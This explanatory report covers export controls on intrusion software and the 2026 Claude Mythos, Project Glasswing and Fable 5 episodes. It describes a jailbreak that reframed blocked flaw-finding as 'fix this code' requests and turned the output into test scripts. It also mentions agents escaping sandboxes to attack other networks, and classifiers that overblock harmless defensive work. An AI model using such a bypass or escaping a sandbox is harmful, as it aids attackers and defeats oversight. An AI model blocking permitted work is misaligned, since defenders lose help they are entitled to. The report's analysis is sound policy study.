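On 20 May 2015, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed requiring a licence to export the controlled software and technology to any destination except Canada (Federal Register, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, 2015). BIS said the software included penetration-testing products, which security teams use to attack their own networks and find weaknesses. The technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers".

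BIS promised to look favourably on some applications, such as exports to American companies' subsidiaries in most countries. But it would normally refuse a licence for anything that had or supported capabilities for zero-day exploits or rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence on a computer. BIS acknowledged that it did not know the rule's effects, and asked whether the rule would harm legitimate vulnerability research.

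The draft would have put coordinated disclosure at a disadvantage to public release. If the tenant lived in Chicago and the lock company was German, she might have needed a licence to send it her unpublished research. The same applied to reports made through a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its products. But export controls do not apply to published material, so she could have posted the exploit online without a licence.

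BIS received almost 300 comments. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement* describes some practical objections. Researchers often report flaws to a company's shared email address without knowing who will read the message. If a foreign employee opened it, the researcher might have exported the flaw by accident. Companies also feared they could not quickly share threat information with their own offices abroad. Harley Geiger of the security firm Rapid7 warned that researchers might need licences to send exploit code across borders.

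Other objections concerned the definition itself. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* reports that Symantec, FireEye and other security companies thought the definition described their own products. Some defensive programs insert themselves into a running system and change its code, much as spyware does. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) raised the concern that the old wording could also have hindered efforts to shut down botnets, networks of hijacked computers that a criminal controls remotely. Shutting one down may require defenders in several countries to exchange copies of the criminal's control software.

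BIS tried to settle the matter by publishing answers to 32 frequently asked questions. Sergey Bratus, a security researcher at Dartmouth College, replied that the answers left the wording too broad and ambiguous (Bratus, 2015). They only provoked more opposition, according to the law firm Covington's *Cyber surveillance* (2018). In 2016 the commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, wrote to industry representatives that the United States would not implement the 2013 controls and would seek to change them.

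Some supporters of the controls thought the critics were exaggerating. Access Now, a digital rights group, analyzed sales brochures and technical documents and found that the controls applied only to a narrow set of systems marketed for intelligence work. King's presentation partly supports this view. In July 2017, before any exemption existed, he listed bug bounty reports and malware samples as uncontrolled, so the American reading was not the only possible one. But he also listed penetration-testing software as controlled, so even the narrower British reading covered a product that defenders buy.

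### Four years to an exemption

Every member of the Wassenaar Arrangement had to agree to any change in the text, and at the December 2016 meeting the United States won only part of what it wanted. The Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017) records new wording for the entries on equipment and software, which now referred to "command and control" of intrusion software instead of operating or communicating with it. The new wording described fewer ordinary security products. The control on technology did not change. The *Langevin Statement on Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Session* quotes Jim Langevin, a Democratic congressman who had campaigned for changes, as "deeply disappointed".

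Members agreed to the exemptions a year later, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (7 December 2017) lists them. The control on technology no longer applies to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means identifying a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for handling it. A separate note exempts ordinary software updates that the system's owner has authorised.

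These exemptions depend on who receives the information and why. A researcher can send details of a flaw to the software's maker, but the exemptions do not cover sending the same details to a spyware firm. They also cover only knowledge, so a company that sells a penetration-testing platform still has to check whether it needs a licence.

### The final American rule

In October 2021, almost four years after the exemptions, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Information Security Controls*, a rule that adopted the amended text and added a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). An exporter who meets the exception's conditions can send a controlled item to most countries without applying for a licence. The exception does not cover countries under the strictest US embargoes, or government customers in a longer list of countries that includes China and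 Russia. It also excludes private customers in some of those countries, but banks, insurers and hospitals there can still receive most of the tools, and vulnerability disclosure to private recipients remains allowed.

An exporter also may not rely on ACE if she knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to interfere with a computer system without its owner's authorisation. This is close to the distinction between testing one's own system and breaking into someone else's.

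| Activity | US draft of 2015 | US rule since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Selling a penetration-testing product to a French bank | Licence needed | Usually no application needed |
| Reporting a flaw privately to a German manufacturer | Licence possibly needed | Exempt |
| Publishing an exploit for anyone to read | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| Selling a spyware platform to the Chinese government | Licence needed, normally refused if it supports zero-day exploits | Licence needed |

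The new version drew much less opposition. BIS received 12 comments and delayed the start from January to 7 March 2022 so it could prepare more guidance. It expected about 1,010 shipments a year in the new categories to qualify for ACE and about 50 to need a licence. BIS based these rough projections on general trade figures, but they suggest that the rule had become much narrower.

Some problems remained when BIS issued the final version on 26 May 2022. One company objected that it would have to check whether a bug bounty hunter worked for a foreign government before communicating with them (Federal Register, 2022). BIS agreed that exporters would sometimes have to check, but kept the requirement because governments could otherwise obtain the tools through intermediaries. Other commenters wanted the exemptions to cover researchers who share exploits for general study rather than to fix a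 particular flaw. BIS replied that the controls had never covered much of this work and promised further guidance.

BIS also added the condition about unauthorised use to a different exception. Otherwise, a seller could have avoided it by adding encryption to a hacking tool and exporting the tool under that exception.

### Whether the controls hindered spyware sellers

By requiring export licences, the controls gave governments some power over the companies that had prompted them. In 2016, Italy revoked the general licence that Hacking Team had used to export its spyware, so the company needed approval for individual sales outside the European Union. In 2023, prosecutors in Munich charged four former FinFisher managers with selling surveillance software abroad without a licence.

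It is harder to say whether fewer people came under surveillance as a result. A government that cannot buy from one company may find another, and the charges against the FinFisher managers came after the company had gone out of business. Governments have not abandoned export controls, however. *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Brockmann, 2026) advises states on using licences against the spread and misuse of commercial hacking tools. It supports a code of practice that a number of countries have endorsed.

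### What applies to a halt

The 2015 draft failed largely because attackers and defenders use software that does the same things. A law that halted any AI system able to write an exploit would have the same problem. The Wassenaar text at least limits its controls on tools to those "specially designed" or modified for the purpose. That phrase suits spyware, but a general-purpose AI model may write excellent exploits even though its developer mainly wanted it to program well. A halt law with the phrase could therefore miss the most capable models, while a law without it could cover almost any model that programs well.

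The ACE condition on unauthorised use looks like a better starting point, though it would be harder to apply to AI. An exporter can investigate a customer for weeks before a sale, while an AI developer may have seconds to decide whether a request comes from a system's owner or an intruder. But the developer can often watch what an agent does during a task, whereas an exporter may learn little about how a customer uses a tool after delivery.

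The long delay is a weaker argument against a halt law. The exemptions took four years to agree on partly because dozens of governments had to consent, and a single legislature could correct its own mistake faster. But BIS gave the public two months to comment on the American draft, and security researchers found its faults before it could take effect, which it never did. An emergency order allows no comment period. Katie Moussouris, who helped renegotiate the controls for the United States, drew the comparison on the website of her company, Luta Security, after the US government used export controls against two Anthropic models in June 2026.

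If BIS refuses a licence, the exporter loses a sale, but customers who already have its hacking tool can keep using it. A halt can cut off those customers too, which makes it more useful in an emergency.

Export controls are also designed for cases in which one person decides to send a tool and another decides to use it. When an AI agent leaves its sandbox and breaks into another company's computers, there may be no buyer to investigate and nobody who chose to attack.

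## Claude Mythos Preview: a developer withholds its own model

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced an AI model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. The company had found that the model could discover and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Instead, it shared the model with selected organisations so that they could repair important software before other developers built similar models.

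Anthropic made this decision itself, citing the model's "large increase in capabilities" in the system card, a long document on the model's abilities and risks. According to hugobowne's *Overview* of that document, the concern was the model's hacking ability, and Anthropic's own safety policy did not require the restriction. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz names only one earlier model that its developer initially withheld from the public entirely, OpenAI's GPT-2, which turned out to be harmless. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 out of general caution, while Anthropic specifically feared that anyone with a credit card could obtain zero-day exploits for most of the world's software.

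Anthropic shared the model through Project Glasswing, which began with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

### What the tests found

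In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compare how well Mythos Preview and the company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, could exploit flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed. Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 and got part of the way in 29 more. The test left out Firefox's sandbox and some other defences, so these exploits would not have been enough to take over an ordinary user's computer.

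A second test covered about a thousand open-source projects. The researchers graded the worst crash each model could cause on a scale from one to five, where five meant full control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached level three once and never higher. Mythos Preview reached level five on ten fully patched programs.

The researchers then had the model look for previously unknown flaws (zero-days), partly because it could not have memorised the answers. In an isolated environment, they gave copies of the model a program, its source code and a short instruction to find a flaw. Each copy started with a different file and could run the program to test suspected flaws. Another copy then discarded trivial findings. The method produced thousands of flaws that the model rated as serious, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost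 less than $20,000 and yielded several dozen other findings. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically to do any of this. The abilities came from general improvements in programming and reasoning.

Britain's AI Security Institute, an outside tester, also found a large improvement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of expert-level exercises that required breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any of these exercises before April 2025. The institute also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22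 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed a second simulation, of an industrial system.

The simulated networks had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. A month later, the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the company attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten, as ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports.

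### Why a head start might help defenders

Security experts once had similar worries about fuzzers, programs that feed random input to software until something crashes. Attackers did use them, but fuzzers are now standard tools for defenders. Carlini and colleagues expect the same of AI models, because software makers will eventually use them to remove flaws before a product ships. The danger is in the years before that, when old software is still full of flaws that a model can easily find. Project Glasswing was meant to let defenders find and fix some of these flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

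For any single flaw, the plan works only if defenders find it, confirm it, fix it and get users to install the patch before attackers have such a model. Suppose attackers will have one in six months. If reviewers need two months to get to a flaw in the electronic lock, the lock company needs one month to write a patch, and the apartment buildings need two months to install it, the locks are fixed with a month to spare. If the flaw waits two more months for review, the patch is installed a month too late. A longer lead doesn't help the tenants if nobody with access to the model examines the lock's software.

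In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have models comparable to Mythos within 6 to 12 months. The nearest rival, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, was much closer than that, and the AI Security Institute had already tested it by May. In February, the institute had estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that both Mythos and GPT-5.5 "substantially exceeded" that trend.

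The head start over attackers does not necessarily end when a rival develops a similar model, though. OpenAI reserved its more permissive version of GPT-5.5 for vetted specialists, so attackers could not simply sign up for it. The head start ends when a developer releases such a model with weak safeguards, publishes its parameters or lets someone steal it. Anthropic cannot easily predict when that will happen, because it depends on the least careful developer with a capable enough model.

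Withholding the model also depends on the security of the partners who receive it. SingerLewak's *Anthropic’s Mythos Preview* (2026) discusses a reported case in which someone obtained unauthorised access to the model through an outside vendor within weeks of the announcement. By 29 April, Anthropic had neither named the vendor nor explained what went wrong. Each additional partner can repair more software, but access could also leak through that partner. Anthropic later made new partners meet its security requirements before they received the model.

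### Flaws found and flaws fixed

When Anthropic announced the model in April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws it had found. The company has since published running totals for its search of open-source software. These exclude what partners find in their own products. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) and a mailing-list post quoting Anthropic give the May figures, and Anthropic's dashboard gives the November figures.

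| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real by reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch roughly doubled, from 6% to 12%. But over those 164 days, reports grew by about 21 a day and known patches by about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the reported flaws that were still open in November, even if Anthropic sent them no more reports. The true backlog is probably somewhat smaller, because Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement, and some of the reports it sent without an outside check will be false positives that need no patch. But a flaw counts as patched once a fix exists, even if few users have installed it.

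In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can include only flaws already patched, which were 75 of the 530 serious ones reported at the time. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

Companies have patched flaws much faster than open-source projects have. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a company's software, used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says this is largely because the companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and the disclosure process.

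The Glasswing partners' results fit this explanation. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

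The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that by October, Anthropic put the number of verified flaws found through Glasswing between April and July at 129,000 or more. Open-source scanning found another 5,500, and more than 33,000 of the combined total had so far been rated serious. Anthropic based the figures on a survey of some of the partners and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. The head start depends on how many of these flaws the partners fixed, which the survey total does not measure.

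### The dispute over the numbers

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck has tracked the project since April and considers the results poor. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) both report 217 fixed flaws. That figure comes from Anthropic's ledger, which lists individual findings, while the company's dashboard shows 629. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) noted a similar mismatch in September, when the ledger listed 202 fixes and the dashboard showed 421.

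Neither number covers what partners do with their own products. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) replies to VulnCheck that flaws Microsoft or Cisco find in their own software and quietly patch never appear in the ledger. That is fair, but it also means outsiders can't check the part of the project that has probably done the most good.

VulnCheck also points to the number of duplicates, which rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months. Garrity takes this as a sign that others are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic waits to report them. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. The increase therefore mostly shows that Anthropic had counted many bugs twice, and the company has since lowered some of its totals. Maintainers had patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them,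 which is better evidence for Garrity's concern.

The share of findings that prove real, 94% in November, includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix, perhaps because no attacker could reach the faulty code. A report can count as correct, then, and still be of little use to the person who receives it. The curl project had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. It decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low severity. Curl has had years of close scrutiny, so other projects may have more serious flaws left to find.

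Claude models also seem to overrate severity. In April, outside reviewers agreed exactly with Claude's rating in 89% of 198 reports. By May, they had examined 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated as serious and confirmed that rating for 62%. Among the flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers only 51.3%. These samples differ too much to show a trend, but they are a reason to treat the headline numbers of serious flaws with caution.

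Garrity's argument that Anthropic exaggerated the threat is weaker. He found 442 entries in the CVE catalogue that credit Anthropic and knew of attackers using only two of those flaws. But attacks would also be rare if defenders had patched the flaws in time. We also can't infer much from published flaws about what criminals would have done with unrestricted access to the model in April.

### Objections to letting Anthropic choose

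Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do. He also objected that Anthropic expected people to trust its data without details. Carlini and colleagues partly agree with him about finding flaws, since they write that Opus 4.6 turned up serious ones almost everywhere they looked. Mythos Preview stood out more in writing exploits, which Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, give as one of the main reasons for the restriction. Even if Schneier is right that other models find flaws just as well, Anthropic could still have had good reason to withhold this one. The AI Security Institute's results also make it hard to dismiss the announcement as publicity.

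In place of the missing details, Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report. When it later releases the full report, anyone can check whether the text matches the fingerprint. A match proves that Anthropic had the report when it published the fingerprint and has not altered it since. It doesn't prove that the flaw is real or serious, which readers can judge only after the report is released.

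The first partners were mostly large American companies that already had strong security teams. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including operators of power, water and healthcare systems. Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion* lists NATO, the European Union's cybersecurity agency and several Korean technology companies among the reported participants, and says the new members come from countries that work closely with the United States. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, so two hundred partners would be at most 0.2% of them.

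This comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because a hospital benefits from a patch to its operating system even if it has no access to the model that found the flaw. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the June partners, a major attack on their software could affect over 100 million people. But the partners' patches would not help a hospital with software it wrote itself, or a manufacturer with products too obscure to interest any partner.

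In August, Anthropic began giving some of these defenders scan results from the successor model without direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that business customers can have their own code scanned and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches, but can't ask the model to write an exploit. The company also created a $35 million fund for open-source security, paid in credits for its models. The credits will help less than that figure suggests if projects lack people to review patches, and The Hacker News cites research showing that AI-written patches can introduce new security problems.

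Anthropic, a private company, decides which organisations get the strongest tool, and some of those it turns away may compete with its partners or with Anthropic itself. The company has suggested that an independent body, with members from government and industry, might eventually be better suited to this work. In the meantime, it has chosen partners in collaboration with the US government, which adds some public oversight but does little to reassure defenders in countries on bad terms with the US. A law could at least set public criteria for access and give applicants a way to appeal.

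Withholding a model can be useful even if rivals will soon have similar ones. Anthropic never claimed that its lead would last, and even a few months were enough for Mozilla to repair hundreds of flaws. The case for withholding is weaker for open-source projects, where a few months of extra warning mostly produced a longer queue of flaws to repair.

### Restricted access compared with a halt

Project Glasswing restricted access to the model, so most potential attackers could not use it, but the partners could keep searching for flaws and prove that those flaws were exploitable. Halting the model whenever it discovered a flaw would have prevented that work, so restricted access seems clearly better for finding and repairing flaws.

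Anthropic restricted the model because of what it could do, before anyone had misused it, so every honest defender without access was in effect a false positive. Since October, the company has reduced this problem by letting vetted security teams apply for one of three levels of access, each with fewer safeguards than the last. Anthropic tested the arrangement with its Opus 5.5 model on 50 cyber tasks. The safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users and 46 for teams with the defensive level of access. They blocked none for teams authorised to carry out simulated attacks, and the model completed 34, as many as it did with no safeguards. The levels therefore distinguish quite sharply between users, provided the vetting is sound.

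Vetting can't deal with everything that goes wrong after access begins. An intruder may steal a partner's credentials, or an agent may leave its sandbox while working for an honest user. Someone then has to cut off the account or stop the agent, a narrow halt that a developer can carry out on its own servers. The reported intrusion through a vendor in April is a good argument for requiring developers to have that ability ready, but a much weaker one for switching the model off for everyone.

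Project Glasswing was also voluntary. Another company with an equally capable model could have released it to the public the same week. A mandate might reasonably require staged access above some tested level of ability. Anthropic moved towards wider release with Claude Fable 5, which made the stronger model broadly available but blocked dual-use security work. In June 2026, the US government ordered the company to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version for vetted defenders.

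## The June 2026 US order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department barred the company from giving foreign nationals access to them without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the order 18 days later, after Anthropic tightened Fable 5's safeguards. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

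### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government several times about the planned 9 June release and that nobody had objected.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way to prompt Fable 5 into doing something its safeguards should have blocked. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models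 down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain.

Anthropic received the formal order at 5:21 p.m. It required the company to get a licence before exporting the models or making them available to any "foreign person", including foreigners living in the United States and some of Anthropic's employees. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the order came with a threat of criminal charges. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5. A developer can evidently switch off a model on its own servers within hours, at least when it decides to comply.

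| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to trusted partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Approved for selected US organisations |
| 30 June | Controls lifted | Controls lifted |
| 1 July | Back worldwide | Back for the approved organisations, with more to follow |

The 26 June approval let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, which makes sense because the government could choose who used it.

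### The government's reasons

The order did not say why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times (2026). The next day, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said on social media that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak and that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to "fix the jail-break or de-deploy the model". According to Sacks, Amodei refused and the government reluctantly turned to export controls. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

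Other officials gave similar accounts anonymously. One told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

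The White House may also have acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to one unnamed source cited in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). It was unclear which group this was, how it had gained access or how the White House had learned of it. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls, and that the company already prohibited use of its products in China.

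If a foreign group was using Mythos, as suspected, a short suspension might have been reasonable while Anthropic traced the intrusion. But the main technical fix before the controls ended was a better filter on Fable 5, which would have done little about that group. This suggests that the jailbreak mattered more to the government's decision.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the order before a House committee. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that assessments were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But Anthropic says that CAISI later tested both Fable 5's new safeguards and the original ones, over which the department had shut the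 model down, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

### What the Amazon researchers found

Katie Moussouris of Luta Security read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and believed she was the only outside expert who had. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers asked Fable 5, Mythos and Anthropic's weaker Opus model to look for security issues in open-source code with publicly known flaws and in new code where they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then asked the models to "fix this code" and, in several manual steps, turned the results into scripts that test the patches.

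Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work. She argued that the behaviour could not "meaningfully be fixed", because a model that won't repair flaws or check its repairs is much less useful to defenders. But Kahn points out in *‘Fix this code’* (2026) that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same process. Moussouris herself told the Washington Examiner that someone could turn the test scripts into code that proves a flaw is exploitable (*Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access*, 2026).

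Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, even Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

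Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had a strong interest in the result. Some independent support came from an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, and signed by about 100 security professionals. According to SC Media, the letter described Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. However, Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not read the Amazon report.

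The comparison also covers only the flaws that Amazon's researchers used, and code with known or deliberately planted flaws is a poor test of what only the strongest model can find. Someone could have asked Fable 5 to fix unfamiliar software containing a much subtler flaw. Given the other safeguards, Anthropic is probably right that the jailbreak gave access only to routine work, but the Amazon examples alone can't establish that.

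Testers could have examined the question directly by trying the same request on harder code. If officials thought Fable 5 was too dangerous to leave running during the tests, they could have ordered a pause of a few days and set a date for the results. That would have been easier to defend than an indefinite order without a stated reason.

### Eighteen days without the models

Anthropic said the order had recalled a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The damage was limited because Anthropic's other models kept working. Fable 5 already passed blocked security requests to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic had found that the two models performed similarly on security tasks because of this. An ordinary customer who switched to Opus 4.8 lost Fable 5's general abilities but probably little of its help with security.

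The security teams with access to Mythos 5 lost more. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said many companies had been using Mythos to find flaws and test their defences. She warned in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that the restriction further cut the time they had to prepare before attackers made full use of such models. Teams that could return to the older Mythos Preview would have lost less, because Mythos 5 scored only modestly higher than Preview on security tests.

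Foreign users had no say in the order. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals in Britain had been piloting the model and that companies had been testing it. In France, the presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau called the shutdown a "wake-up call" about dependence on other countries' technology. Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, advised companies to plan for AI models becoming unavailable.

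Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. It said each day without Fable 5 disrupted its product and operations, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*. Gizmodo noted that the public had been able to use the model for little more than three days. A shutdown after a year of use would presumably have hurt far more businesses.

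Nobody has published a count of flaws that went unrepaired because of the order, so the harm to security is hard to measure. The benefit is even harder to measure, since attacks that the order prevented might leave no trace. Anthropic said on 12 June that no one had shown it a jailbreak that had led to a harmful result, and the government has not publicly identified an attack that the shutdown stopped. Attackers could still use the other models that had reproduced Amazon's results, so the order probably did little to stop anyone from using that technique.

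Josh Kamdjou, the head of the email security company Sublime Security, was more cautious than most critics. He thought the government shouldn't necessarily restrict Mythos yet, but that models might later become able to seriously harm American companies. He saw a large gap between understanding a flaw and using it to carry out an operation.

The order may also have made companies less willing to share information. A legal expert who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg Government asked why a developer would cooperate voluntarily if it believed that inaccurate government tests could lead to such drastic action. Some researchers may also keep quiet about a jailbreak if reporting it can take a product away from everyone who uses it, while a competitor might be tempted to report a minor one straight to the government.

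### The new classifier

Anthropic got Fable 5 back online partly by training a safety classifier to recognise the technique Amazon had used. The company says the classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases. Each block automatically stops a single request. Fable 5 then notifies the user, and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

The classifiers sort security requests into four groups. Fable 5 should refuse everything in the most dangerous group, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power plant. It should also refuse high-risk dual-use work, which includes penetration testing, writing exploits and finding flaws that other widely available models cannot. Low-risk work, such as finding flaws that other models can find, is often allowed. Benign tasks, such as debugging or fixing a known flaw, should go through.

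In practice, the classifiers also stop many requests in the last two groups. Anthropic sets them to block anything that does not look clearly safe, and calls the extra blocked requests a "safety margin". A jailbreak has to get through this margin before it reaches anything dangerous. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and says Amazon's technique unblocked only requests within it.

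The classifiers' false positives disrupt harmless work. At launch, Fable 5 switched to the weaker model in under 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) notes that this figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false positive. It also covers all kinds of users, and a security team would trigger the classifiers much more often than someone planning a holiday. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

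Moussouris had predicted this and called it "friendly fire" in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. She also worried that other American developers would adopt oversensitive filters to avoid similar orders. Most defenders will never qualify for Mythos 5, so the public model's filter determines how much help they get.

### How many stops are right

A filter that catches nearly all malicious requests can still block mostly harmless ones. Suppose a model receives a million security requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. A filter that catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the others will block 990 malicious requests and 49,950 harmless ones, so only about 2% of the requests it blocks are malicious. These numbers are illustrative, because Anthropic's 99% figure applies only to the Amazon technique and nobody outside the company knows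 what share of requests is malicious.

| Halt | Malicious requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Share of stops that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that wrongly stops 5% | 990 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Filter that wrongly stops 1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9.0% |
| Whole model switched off | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |

The first filter stops about 50 harmless requests for each malicious one. If a defender loses ten minutes to each false positive, because she has to rephrase her request or use the weaker model's answer, then 50 of them add up to nearly eight and a half hours. The filter is worth having if stopping a malicious request prevents, on average, more harm than that lost time causes. A working exploit for a flaw in hospital software could easily cause far more.

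The filter is harder to justify if attackers can get the same answer elsewhere. If nine out of ten blocked attackers simply use another model, the filter hinders only 99 of the 990 and stops about 500 harmless requests for each attacker it hinders. At ten minutes per request, defenders lose 84 hours for each of those attackers. A ratio of 50 to 1 is therefore easiest to justify for abilities that only the strongest models have, such as writing difficult exploits, and much harder to justify for the kind of work in the Amazon report, which weaker models could also do.

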